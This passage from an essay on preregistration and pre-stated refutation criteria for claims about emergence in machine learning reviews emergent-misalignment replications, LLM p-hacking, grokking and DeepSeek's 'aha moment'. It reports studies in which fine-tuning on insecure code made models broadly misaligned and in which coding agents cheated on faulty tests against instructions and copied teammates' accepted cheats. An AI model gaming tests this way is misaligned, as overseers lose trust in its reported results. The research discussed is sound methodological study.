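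The existence claim meets the threshold for replication. In their replications with GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein found a difference of 11.7 points on the eight questions, and Costa and Vicente found one of 28 points. Wang and colleagues' work does not count towards the threshold because they rewrote the code, but it adds three seeds and a plausible mechanism.

The generality claim for insecure code falls short. The required difference is 1 point on Schreiber and Goldstein's ten-point scale, and four of their 12 models had an average difference that large. The formal verdict would be undetermined because they used two seeds instead of five. But three more models would have to reach 1 point, and of the eight that did not, only Qwen3-30B-Base came close, with an average of 0.67.

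A separate claim about harmful fine-tuning data in general would have much stronger support. All 12 models got significantly worse after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, and six of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested shifted by more than 0.1 on average across 13 datasets. That claim would need its own threshold and a list of datasets fixed before testing.

The claim about intent would also need one. It rests on the contrast between ordinary insecure code and the same code written for a security course, and few of the replications included that control. Nadaf included it in a test of a 14-billion-parameter model. Copies trained on ordinary insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and copies trained on the educational version 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the original order. Insecure code has a weak effect in a model of this size, so this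 doesn't refute the result in GPT-4o. The obvious next step would be to repeat the educational control in GPT-4o or another strongly affected model.

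## Registering the plan before the data exist

The replication threshold sketched for emergent misalignment would mean little if Betley and colleagues had written it after seeing the replication results. A result is weaker evidence when researchers chose the rule to fit it, and the more rules they could have chosen, the weaker the evidence.

### One test or the best of ten

Suppose a test has a 5% chance of supporting a false claim, the conventional limit. If researchers run ten independent tests of a false claim, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If they publish only one positive test, readers will still take its error rate to be 5%.

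Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims are true, and a test passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If researchers run one fixed test per claim, 240 true claims and 35 false ones pass, so a claim that passes has an 87% chance of being true. If they instead try ten independent analyses and report the best, about 281 false claims pass, and with the same 240 true claims the chance falls to 46%. The extra analyses would also pass some true claims that failed the first time, which raises the figure to 52% at most.

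| Independent analyses tried | False claims that pass, out of 700 | Chance that a passing claim is true, if 240 true claims pass | The same, if extra attempts also help true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 87% | 87% |
| 3 | 100 | 71% | 75% |
| 10 | 281 | 46% | 52% |

Real analyses usually share data, so they are not independent, and running ten of them might raise the chance of a false positive only as much as running three independent ones. Readers rarely know how many analyses were run. Someone who thinks one and ten analyses are equally likely should be about 60% confident in a claim that passes. A dated plan that names a single test would raise this to 87% without changing the experiment.

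Accurately reporting the number of tests can give much of the same protection as registering a plan. If researchers disclose that they ran ten tests, readers can require a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05, which brings the overall risk of a false positive back to about 5%.

### How many analyses there are to choose from

Psychologists call the choices open to a researcher "researcher degrees of freedom". *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about thirty of them for experiments on language models, including the model and its version, the wording of the prompt, the token limit, the treatment of refusals and the rule for turning an answer into a number. Each choice multiplies the number of ways to run the experiment, and most of the choices don't appear in the published paper.

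To show how much a researcher's choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models exhibit anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull a later estimate towards it. She ran 2,430 versions of one experiment, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On her index, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. Scores across the versions ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies and reported that all three show human-like anchoring.

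Some of this spread may come from real differences among the nine models and among the five questions, rather than from error. The result mainly shows that "language models exhibit anchoring" is too vague to test, as is the claim that language models become misaligned when trained on narrow harmful data. Registering one of the 2,430 versions would give an honest answer, but only to a very narrow question. For a broader claim, Vaccaro suggests registering a set of versions and a rule for combining their results.

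Horton and colleagues, who use language models to simulate economic behaviour, see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. This argument also applies to much research on emergence. Opus and Lu trained 64 networks in under four hours. Even when training is expensive, rescoring the outputs with another metric costs almost nothing.

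Registration is still needed when the code is published, although a common view in machine learning is that it isn't, since anyone can rerun the experiment. Published code reproduces only the version that the authors chose to publish and doesn't show how many others they tried first, so Vaccaro's registration template also includes the history of pilot tests.

### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

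Preregistration in medicine works partly because nobody can see the patients' outcomes before treating them. With a released language model, a researcher can collect the answers, find an analysis that gives the result they want and then register it as a plan. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers finalise the prompt, settings and analysis on current models, register them with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the test on the first eligible model released afterwards.

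They tried this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by a human or an AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so presumably none were AI-generated. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food logs and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day should have been lower about half the time.

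Thomas and colleagues ran 11 configurations (combinations of prompt, format and settings) on 20 models from four companies. Some prompts were slanted, for instance by suggesting that polished wording is a sign of AI. They counted a configuration as having "hacked" a model if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or judged the second day lower in at least 53% of the food-log pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration also hacked the next model to be released. It did not in 17 of 23 cases on the reviews (73.9%) and in 32 of 44 on the food logs (72.7%).

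The threshold for the food logs was low. A model guessing at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so a fresh test would block about 69% of purely lucky hacks, close to the rate observed. Only two of the 44 cases reached 59%, the paper's level for statistical significance on 100 items. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a new test removes small, lucky shifts, but weaker evidence about strong manipulation. When the researchers always chose the configuration that looked most promising, the next model still blocked at least 60% of the hacks.

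They also registered their own study, on March 25, 2026. The first eligible model released after that was xAI's Grok 4.20. Seven configurations had hacked the model before it, GPT 5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the true blocking rate could be from about 49% to 97%. The registration had not listed GPT 5.4 among the pilot models, but using it did not inflate the blocking rate, because all five configurations that had hacked the release before it, GPT 5.3 Chat, also failed on Grok 4.20.

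To check that the method could still detect real differences, Thomas and colleagues also resampled the food logs to create some. Testing on the next model detected these about as often as repeating the test on the same model. The median wait for the next release was about ten days. Waiting for a new model without registering a plan would not give the same protection, since four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one configuration.

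Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, fixed their rules in advance but tested existing models. They call registering a test for a model not yet released a stronger standard than their own. That method suits claims about models in general. For example, someone who believes that training on insecure code makes most large chat models misaligned could register the experiment for the next three open-weight releases. The method can't refute a claim that the effect exists in GPT-4o, because a null result in a later model would not show that it is absent from GPT-4o.

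### Seventeen registered experiments on cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Before each experiment, Vaid registered a protocol that fixed the sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and predicted a range for each result.

The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. Correct code fails such a test, and the instructions forbade writing code to get around it. Agents could fail the test or report it as faulty, but making it pass counted as cheating. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

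The team instructions also included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, so this result could not show that the cheating emerged from teamwork. The next experiment varied the sentence and the team separately. Single agents who read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents who did not read it cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence had caused most of the early cheating. Registering the earlier experiment could not have revealed this, because a plan fixes the comparison without ensuring that only one thing differs between the groups.

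When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, the share of gpt-5.6-luna agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96%. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks is more limited. It spread from neighbour to neighbour on one programming problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

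Outsiders cannot yet check these results against the protocols, which Vaid keeps in the project's repository and will release with the published article. The paper's most striking number, an odds ratio of 119 for the effect of seeing an accepted cheat, comes from a pooled analysis that Vaid planned after the experiments. The paper discloses this and treats only the tests within each experiment as confirmatory.

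### What a time stamp can prove

Many AI researchers keep their plans in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files as "commits". Each commit has a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents and the commits before it, so changing an old version alters every later hash. But the date comes from the author's own computer, and the owner of a private repository can rebuild its whole history. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) calls its Git time stamp immutable, which is true only once somebody else holds a copy. The paper more accurately calls the time stamp "a record, not a gate". The project had a program to block publication of any result without an earlier plan, but nobody switched it on.

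Publishing the plan's history is better. For *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) released a repository containing the plan, the data and the one revision made before data collection, and reported that the result was the opposite of the prediction. A commit can still carry a false date, so *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) relies on the activity log kept by GitHub, the repository's host, to show when each version arrived. The project's software also checked before each stage that the frozen files had not changed, and stopped if they had.

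Registries such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted keep a dated copy of the plan that the authors cannot alter. Authors who want to keep the plan secret temporarily can register only its hash or ask for an embargo. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) registered hashes with OSF at four milestones, but the evidence for the timing of its follow-up work is in private records. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) registered one part of its plan before a pilot and the other before the main test. Its code would run only from the registered version.

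A registry date proves that a plan existed by then, but the data may have existed already. The decision rule in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) predates the first compressed model in the study, but the researchers made those models themselves, so readers have to trust them about when the models first existed. With the next-model method, another company releases the model, and the release date shows whether the plan came first.

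Random seeds need their own protection, because a researcher could try many and register the ones that work. In *TypedCSIP*, a study of classifying conflicts between Chinese laws, Liu and Tan (2026) computed their 18 seeds from the hash of an earlier registered plan, a calculation anyone can repeat, and committed to adding no more. This makes it hard to pick favourable seeds one by one. But the hash already existed when they wrote the new plan, so in principle they could have tried the seeds before registering it. Computing the seeds from a public random number published after registration would prevent this.

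The registry also shows that Liu and Tan had an earlier plan, with nine seeds, whose method narrowly failed the same decision rule. One day after registering that plan, they registered the new one, with twice as many seeds and a redesigned method. The redesigned method passed, with an average gain of 0.92 points where the rule required 0.8. When they later ran the old method on the new seeds, it gained 1.14 points, so the redesign probably did not cause the pass. Liu and Tan disclosed all this, and readers can confirm in the registry that there were two attempts.

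| Form of record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private repository | The order in which the authors say they worked | Whether any of the dates are true |
| Public repository with the host's log | The plan was online by a certain date | Whether the authors had already seen results |
| Third-party registry | The same, with a copy that the authors cannot change | Whether they had seen results, or registered other plans |
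| Seeds computed from an earlier hash | The authors did not choose each seed freely | Whether they had already tried those seeds |
| Registry, plus a model released later | The test data did not exist when the authors registered | Whether they registered other plans |

Filing multiple plans can undermine any form of record. Someone who privately registers ten analyses and publishes the one that works has the same 40% risk of a false positive as before. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-identical submissions and OSF makes registrations public after any embargo ends. These measures help only if somebody looks for the plans that never led to a paper.

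### What happened in psychology and medicine

Registered reports are a strict form of preregistration in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Psychology has used them the longest. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

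The 96% is implausible on its own. Even if every hypothesis in those papers had been true, tests that detect a true effect 80% of the time would have supported only 80% of them. There must have been some selection, unless the tests were far more powerful than is usual in psychology. It is less clear how much of the gap registration explains, because researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they consider less likely.

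Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers deposit a plan and the journal decides later whether to publish, has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others on similar topics. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects, but they did have larger samples, and their researchers more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed. Larger samples detect more true effects, which could have hidden a fall in false positives, but the study gives no good evidence of one. Two earlier comparisons had found fewer positive results in preregistered studies, but both counted registered reports among them. One likely reason for the difference between the two formats is that journals can still reject an ordinary preregistered study because its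 results are negative.

Authors may also depart from a plan without saying so. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen et al., 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies from one leading psychology journal against their plans. Only two had no deviations. One disclosed all its deviations, and nine disclosed none. A deviation can be an improvement, but readers can judge that only if they know about it.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the same US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

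Because the registered trials were also the later ones, other changes over the same years could explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some of them. The share of trials that used a placebo, for example, was 60% before and 64% after. Their best evidence for the effect of registration comes from the later group, where 12 of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. Without a registered main outcome, researchers could have presented that measure as the result.

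In cancer research, by contrast, reports of registered trials of new drugs favoured the drug as often as reports of unregistered ones, according to *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*. The researchers controlled for sample size, industry funding and other factors. They suggest that sponsors may have registered the most promising trials early. Registration may have prevented some bias in such trials without lowering the share of positive results, so this share is a poor measure of whether registration works.

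In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories had discovered and replicated 16 new findings in social and behavioural science by using large samples and preregistration. UC Santa Barbara announced the paper as evidence that high replicability is achievable. Bak-Coleman and Devezer then wrote a critique, and *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper after an investigation of more than seven months, according to a statistics blog post, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024). According to the retraction notice, Protzko and colleagues had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although the paper said they had. *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes the notice, which also cites "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data".

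The word "preregistered" on a paper means little until somebody checks the plan against the main claim. Researchers could register every training run in a study of emergence and still wait until they see the results to choose which curve to put in the abstract.

### Exploration and weak theories

Critics of preregistration worry that it discourages unplanned discoveries. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore as long as they label the results as exploratory. Betley and colleagues did roughly this when they reported the rate of misaligned answers on their hand-picked questions separately from the much lower rate on the preregistered ones.

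*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers. They judged the registered reports more rigorous and equally novel and creative. These ratings cover only completed research, so they cannot show whether the format discourages people from trying something unusual.

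Szollosi and colleagues raise a deeper objection in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020). They argue that many findings in psychology fail because the underlying theories are too vague to yield clear predictions, and that registering a vague prediction does not make it more precise. If a theory is precise, it already determines the prediction and much of the analysis, so registration adds little. A comment on the Protzko retraction, *Psychological Science Needs to Re-orient from a Data Primacy*, also calls for putting theory ahead of data.

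They are right about vague theories. Li and Sreedhar wrote down their falsifiers before reading their results, yet one of those falsifiers was very unlikely to refute even a useless theory. Registration can't make a weak test severe. At most, it leaves a record that lets critics see how weak the test was.

The argument about precise theories is less convincing for research on emergence, where even the best theories leave many choices open. The theory in *Omnigrok* gives a formula for the delay before grokking, but researchers must still choose when to stop training a network that has not yet grokked. Truong and colleagues at first stopped too early and drew the wrong conclusion. A registered plan would have made them state the training limit in advance, and a reviewer could have asked whether it was long enough.

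## Would these requirements have caught the artifacts?

The requirements came from the disputes over emergent abilities, grokking and emergent misalignment, so they should be expected to fit those disputes. A claim that played no part in forming them is a fairer test. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in one of its models, a point in training at which the model began to review its own work. Within two months, other researchers had found the same behaviour in the model DeepSeek had started from.

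### The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model (one trained to predict text but not yet trained as an assistant). The model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, programming or logic, a program checked the final answers, and each update made successful answers more likely. DeepSeek gave it no examples of careful reasoning to imitate at this stage. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

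The report includes an answer from partway through training in which the model, while solving an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) quotes an early description of this moment as a phase in which the model "learns to allocate more thinking time to a problem". In a January 2026 revision, DeepSeek characterised it by a sudden increase in the word "wait", which hardly occurred early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The company also counted ten "reflective" words, including "wait", "but" and "check", which became five to seven times as common during training.

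Several small projects reported the same "aha moment" within days. Zeng, Huang and colleagues wrote that they saw it after just a few steps of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open base model from Alibaba.

On February 7, 16 days after DeepSeek's preprint, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replied with a blog post, *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They had given 500 mathematics questions to base models, before any reinforcement learning, and searched 40,000 answers per model for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". Models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math families all used such phrases, but Llama-3.1-8B did not. They also tried an example question from Zeng and colleagues' post on the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it already corrected itself, so that replication had reproduced something the model could do before training.

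None of these was DeepSeek's own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The same group tested it with DeepSeek's prompt in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 21, 2025) and found that it already wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero did so more often, but this didn't reliably make its answers more accurate. For questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, the researchers sampled 100 answers each and compared those with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate.

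Self-reflection therefore became more frequent during reinforcement learning but did not first appear then. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) makes the same distinction for a small Qwen model, which reflected on its own but far less often than a version fine-tuned to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model.

### Where the word came from

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the word stayed below 0.05 uses per thousand tokens. Models learned the word from text instead. In the open model OLMo-3, its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during a middle stage of training, when the developers added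 examples of written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised it from about 5 to 12.

In these models, reinforcement learning usually amplified an existing habit and rarely created a new one. However, the largest model had only 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1-Zero's size, and a model can reflect without writing "wait". The size of the increase also depended on the sampling settings. When sampled with less randomness, the final OLMo-3 model used "wait" 76.5 times per thousand tokens instead of 12.

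An instrument check would have been useful here too. Kou and colleagues used two language models to judge whether sentences from OLMo-3 revised an earlier step. One model's labels showed the share of revisions falling from 26% to 13% over reinforcement learning. Human experts labelled the same 60 sentences and found that it rose from 1% to 16%. The other model's labels also showed an increase.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, proposed a definition strict enough to test. An "aha moment" occurs on a given problem at a given checkpoint if three conditions hold:

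1. Every earlier checkpoint rarely solved the problem.
2. Every earlier checkpoint rarely changed its approach partway through an answer.
3. At this checkpoint, answers that change approach are correct more often than the model's answers overall.

The starting model counts as an earlier checkpoint, so the second condition requires measuring it. Of more than a million answers from models that researchers trained, about 6% contained a change of approach, and only 1.79% of samples met the full definition.

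In the study's main model, answers that changed approach were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the others. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because more than four fifths of the changes came from sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved. On mathematics the figures were 14% and 33%, and comparing answers to the same problem reduced the gap to about 8 points. Training had improved the model's mathematics only from 31% to 35%, so the study is weak evidence about a model as heavily trained as R1-Zero.

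### What was missing

None of the seven parts of a pre-stated test requires researchers to measure the model before training. DeepSeek could have chosen its list of reflective words in advance, predicted a threefold rise, registered the plan and passed easily. A replication threshold would have made matters worse, because several outside teams reported the effect within days. If the threshold had been two teams, the claim would have counted as confirmed, even though the replications also left out the measurement before training.

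The requirements don't include a baseline because the researchers in the disputes that led to them already had one without needing a rule. A scaling curve includes the smaller models, a grokking curve starts at the first training step, and Betley and colleagues tested GPT-4o before fine-tuning it.

The first requirement, to state the claim exactly, would have come closest to catching the error. Anyone who has to put a number on "absent" would probably measure the base model, but it is better to ask for the measurement outright. With illustrative numbers, the clause could read:

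> Before training, we will give the base model 500 problems, using the same prompt, sampling settings and scoring as for later checkpoints. If more than 1% of its answers go back over an earlier step, we will say that training made self-reflection more common, not that self-reflection emerged.

The term "aha moment" also lacked a clear definition. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) lists four replications with models that also read images, and credits two of them with an aha moment. It defines the term as the autonomous development of advanced problem-solving strategies, which leaves much to judgement. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) points out that reflection alone can't define the moment if base models already reflect.

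The requirement to list rival causes would have exposed two further problems. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and attributes a jump in performance and answer length at that step to the change. The spikes in "wait" came after step 8,000, so the longer limit may have contributed to them, especially if the count was per answer and not per thousand tokens. Continuing to train a copy of the model under the old limit would have tested this.

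The other problem concerns the growth in answer length, which many researchers took as a sign of increasing reflection. DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, divides the learning signal for each answer by the answer's length. If a wrong answer gets a penalty of 1, each token receives a penalty of 0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens but only 0.001 in one of 1,000. Liu and colleagues showed that training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. This is unlikely to explain all of the growth, because the same formula favours short correct answers, yet R1-Zero's correct answers and its wrong answers were each eight times as long as the base model's.

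### Seven cases

The table covers six claims from the earlier disputes, plus the "aha moment". The criteria use only methods that existed when the claims were made, and their numbers are illustrative.

| Case | Claim as first made | Criterion the authors could have written | Later result | Verdict | Requirement that did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp arithmetic abilities (2022) | Accuracy stays near zero, then jumps at a certain model size | Give up the claim if the number of wrong digits already falls steadily while exact match is flat | It fell steadily from the smallest GPT-3 model up | Artifact caught | Metric |
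| Unpredictable abilities (2022) | Nobody could have predicted the jumps from smaller models | Give up the claim if a forecast made beforehand comes within 10 points | Some short-range forecasts succeeded and others failed | Undecided, because it depends on which forecasts count | None |
| Grokking (2022) | A network can generalise long after it has fitted its training examples | Give up the claim if fewer than five of ten seeds do so within a million steps | All ten of Howe's ordinary networks did | Sound finding kept | Number of runs |
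| Weight norm as the cause of grokking (2022) | A network groks when its norm falls to a certain range | Give up the claim if three of ten networks grok with the norm held fixed | All twelve of Truong's did | Wrong cause caught | Rival causes |
| Induction heads (2022) | The heads form abruptly and improve the use of earlier text | Give up the claim if one-layer models, which cannot form them, improve as well | They improved only when altered so that the circuit could form | Sound finding kept | Negative control |
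| Generality of emergent misalignment (2025) | Training on insecure code can make models broadly misaligned | Call the effect general only if more than half of 12 open-weight models show it | About four of 12 did, with at most two seeds each | Existence supported, generality undecided | Replication threshold |
| "Aha moment" (2025) | Self-reflection emerges during reinforcement learning | Give up the claim if reflective words become less than three times as common | They became five to seven times as common, but the base model already reflected | Artifact missed | None; a baseline was missing |

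The requirements would have caught two of the three mistaken claims and kept both sound findings. The other two disputes were largely about definitions, namely what counts as a prediction and how many models make an effect general. The weight norm dispute was also partly about definitions.

The requirements caught two artifacts, but both come from the disputes that shaped the requirements, and they missed the only artifact from outside those disputes. One miss is weak evidence of how often the requirements would fail, since by the same arithmetic as for training runs it is compatible with a true catch rate as high as 95%. Keeping both sound findings is likewise compatible with wrongly rejecting up to 78% of sound findings. Both figures assume that the cases are a random sample of emergence claims, which they are not.

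### How hindsight helps the requirements

These cases are famous because somebody checked them. Most emergence claims have not been checked. Berti and colleagues note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue remain untested for an internal mechanism. Nobody can tell how the requirements would have performed on claims whose truth is still unknown.

Knowing the answer also makes it easy to choose a threshold that gives the right verdict. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose by 72 points while the model grew thirteenfold, an average of about 19 points per doubling. The illustrative kill criterion for addition was a rise of less than 20 points at every doubling, which would refute the claim of sharpness if the rise was steady. A threshold of 15 points would also have looked reasonable in 2022, but it could not have refuted the claim, however accuracy changed between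 the two sizes.

Hindsight helps in the same way when choosing which rival causes to test. It seems obvious now that larger weights also produce larger logits and that a base model needs testing, but the original researchers did not check either.

A fair trial would have people write criteria for new claims immediately, then wait for the follow-up work. Kou and colleagues did something similar with their own predictions about "wait", several of which failed. They expected the word to become less closely associated with errors as OLMo-3 used it more. To test this, they gave the model partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic mistake. After reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 74% of the solutions with a mistake, up from 47%, and 25% of the correct ones, up from 20%, so it had become a better signal of errors. Their rules also failed to settle one comparison. Criteria written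 without knowledge of the result can evidently refute their authors' predictions, but this doesn't show that they catch more artifacts than ordinary research does.

### Sound findings that a stricter rule would have killed

The table's clean record on sound findings depends on lenient criteria. Small changes would have given a different result.

A plan for the original grokking experiment could reasonably have called for training to stop at 100,000 steps, a hundred times as many as the network needed to fit its training examples. The researchers would then have missed the later jump and concluded that the network had only memorised those examples, much as an early cut-off misled Truong and colleagues.

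Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The timing depends on the learning rate and the batch size, so if they had made that window part of their claim, later work with other settings would have refuted it even though the heads were real. Precise predictions make a test more severe, but they can also make a sound idea fail over an incidental detail.

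Emergent misalignment would have been at greater risk of going unreported. A rule requiring the effect in most models before publication might have kept the GPT-4o result from appearing, since insecure code had no significant harmful effect on six of the twelve models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested. The team that found the effect in GPT-4o might also have started with one of those six models and dropped the idea.

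Even requiring a baseline could do damage if the rule were too strict. If DeepSeek had promised to abandon its claim on finding any self-reflection in the base model, it would have had to give up a true finding, that reinforcement learning makes self-reflection much more common, along with the false one. The gain in accuracy did not depend on either finding.

A strict rule in 2022 would have done the most harm if it had applied to exploratory work. Wei and colleagues compiled their catalogue from published curves, so they could not have usefully registered it in advance. Without the catalogue, Schaeffer and colleagues would have had no list of jumps to explain, and there would have been less reason to run the later forecasting studies. Little would have been lost if the rule had only required Wei and colleagues to call the abilities candidates until somebody tested them on new models. A kill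 criterion should restrict what people may claim without restricting what they may publish or pursue.

### How quickly ordinary criticism worked

Opponents of these requirements can point out that researchers corrected all of these claims without registering anything.

| Claim | First published | Correction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities appear sharply | June 2022 | Schaeffer and colleagues, April 2023 | 10 months |
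| Grokking requires a falling norm | October 2022 | Counterexamples from 2024 on, direct test in 2026 | Over a year for the first, over three years for the test |
| Insecure code makes models misaligned in general | February 2025 | Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026 | About a year or more |
| Self-reflection emerged in R1-Zero | January 22, 2025 | Other base models on February 7, DeepSeek's own on March 21 | 16 days, then 58 days |

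The "aha moment" is the best evidence for this view. The requirements would have missed the error, but outsiders found it in 16 days. They could do so because the models were public and anyone with enough computing power could query the base model. Open criticism draws on everyone who reads the paper, so it can include checks that a plan's authors didn't think of. It also doesn't suppress the original claim, which has already been published. Conventional peer review helped as well. As Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the referees' comments led DeepSeek to describe its model in less human terms.

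But publishing a correction does not necessarily change what people believe. DeepSeek's revision of January 2026, ten months after the test of the company's base model, still describes the moment as one that "clearly shows the self-evolution process". In November 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists* still introduced it to newcomers as a particularly intriguing observation.

Quick corrections can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues' reanalysis of LaMDA stood for 11 months before Du and colleagues cast serious doubt on it. Sea AI Lab's first post questioned the "aha moment" six weeks before the lab tested the model in question. The lab turned out to be right, but critics, like the original researchers, choose their metrics and models after seeing the claim.

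The speed of correction also varied widely, and the compute needed for the tests does not explain why. Holding the weight norm fixed in a small network takes much less compute than running a model with 685 billion parameters, yet the norm was first tested directly after more than three years, and DeepSeek's base model was tested after two months. The "aha moment" claim implied that the base model did not reflect, which anyone could check. The norm claim could mean three different things, and a counterexample to one did not refute the others. If *Omnigrok* had included a kill criterion, critics would have known which experiment to run.

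## Who could enforce the requirements, and at what cost

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark could probably have written a kill criterion for *Omnigrok* in an afternoon, but nobody required one. Conferences, journals, funders and AI companies could all require kill criteria, though each would need someone to check that researchers had complied.

### Conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and NeurIPS and ICML are two of the most important. NeurIPS (2026) rejects without review any submission that lacks its 16-item checklist. In item 7, authors state whether their paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or other information about statistical significance. They answer yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification. A "no" is generally not grounds for rejection, and the instructions list the cost of computation as an acceptable reason.

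Authors should also state which source of variation their error bars cover, such as the starting weights or the choice of test data, but they can choose the source. A team that trains one model per size, tests each on 1,000 questions and calculates error bars from the questions can truthfully answer yes, even though those error bars would not reflect variation between seeds.

The 2021 version was more specific, and better for emergence claims, because it named random seeds. In *standard error of what now*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) quotes its only line on statistics, which mentions error bars "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times". Recht considers that a reasonable question but objects to the longer statistical rules introduced from 2023 onward.

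ICML (2024) used the same wording in its paper guidelines. In this year's author instructions, ICML (2026) encourages authors to submit code and promises to consider reproducibility, but does not mention error bars. ICML's review form for the main track covers whether the experiments are well designed and support the claims, but also does not mention error bars or repeated runs. None of these documents has a question about what result would have made the authors give up their claim.

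Most evidence on compliance concerns simpler requirements than stating in advance what would refute a claim. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check whether each of 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 documented seven items, including code, data and hardware. The share of experimental papers that linked to code rose from 13% to 69%, but the improvement began before the conferences introduced checklists. Documentation improved faster after the checklist in only 15 of the 35 combinations of item and conference, no more than chance would produce.

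That comparison is slightly biased against checklists. When 90% of papers already document an item, that share can't keep rising at its old rate, and ICML had only two years of data after the change. One item, the description of the hardware, improved faster at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS its rate of improvement went from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year. Authors can describe their hardware in a sentence, so checklists may work best for information they already have.

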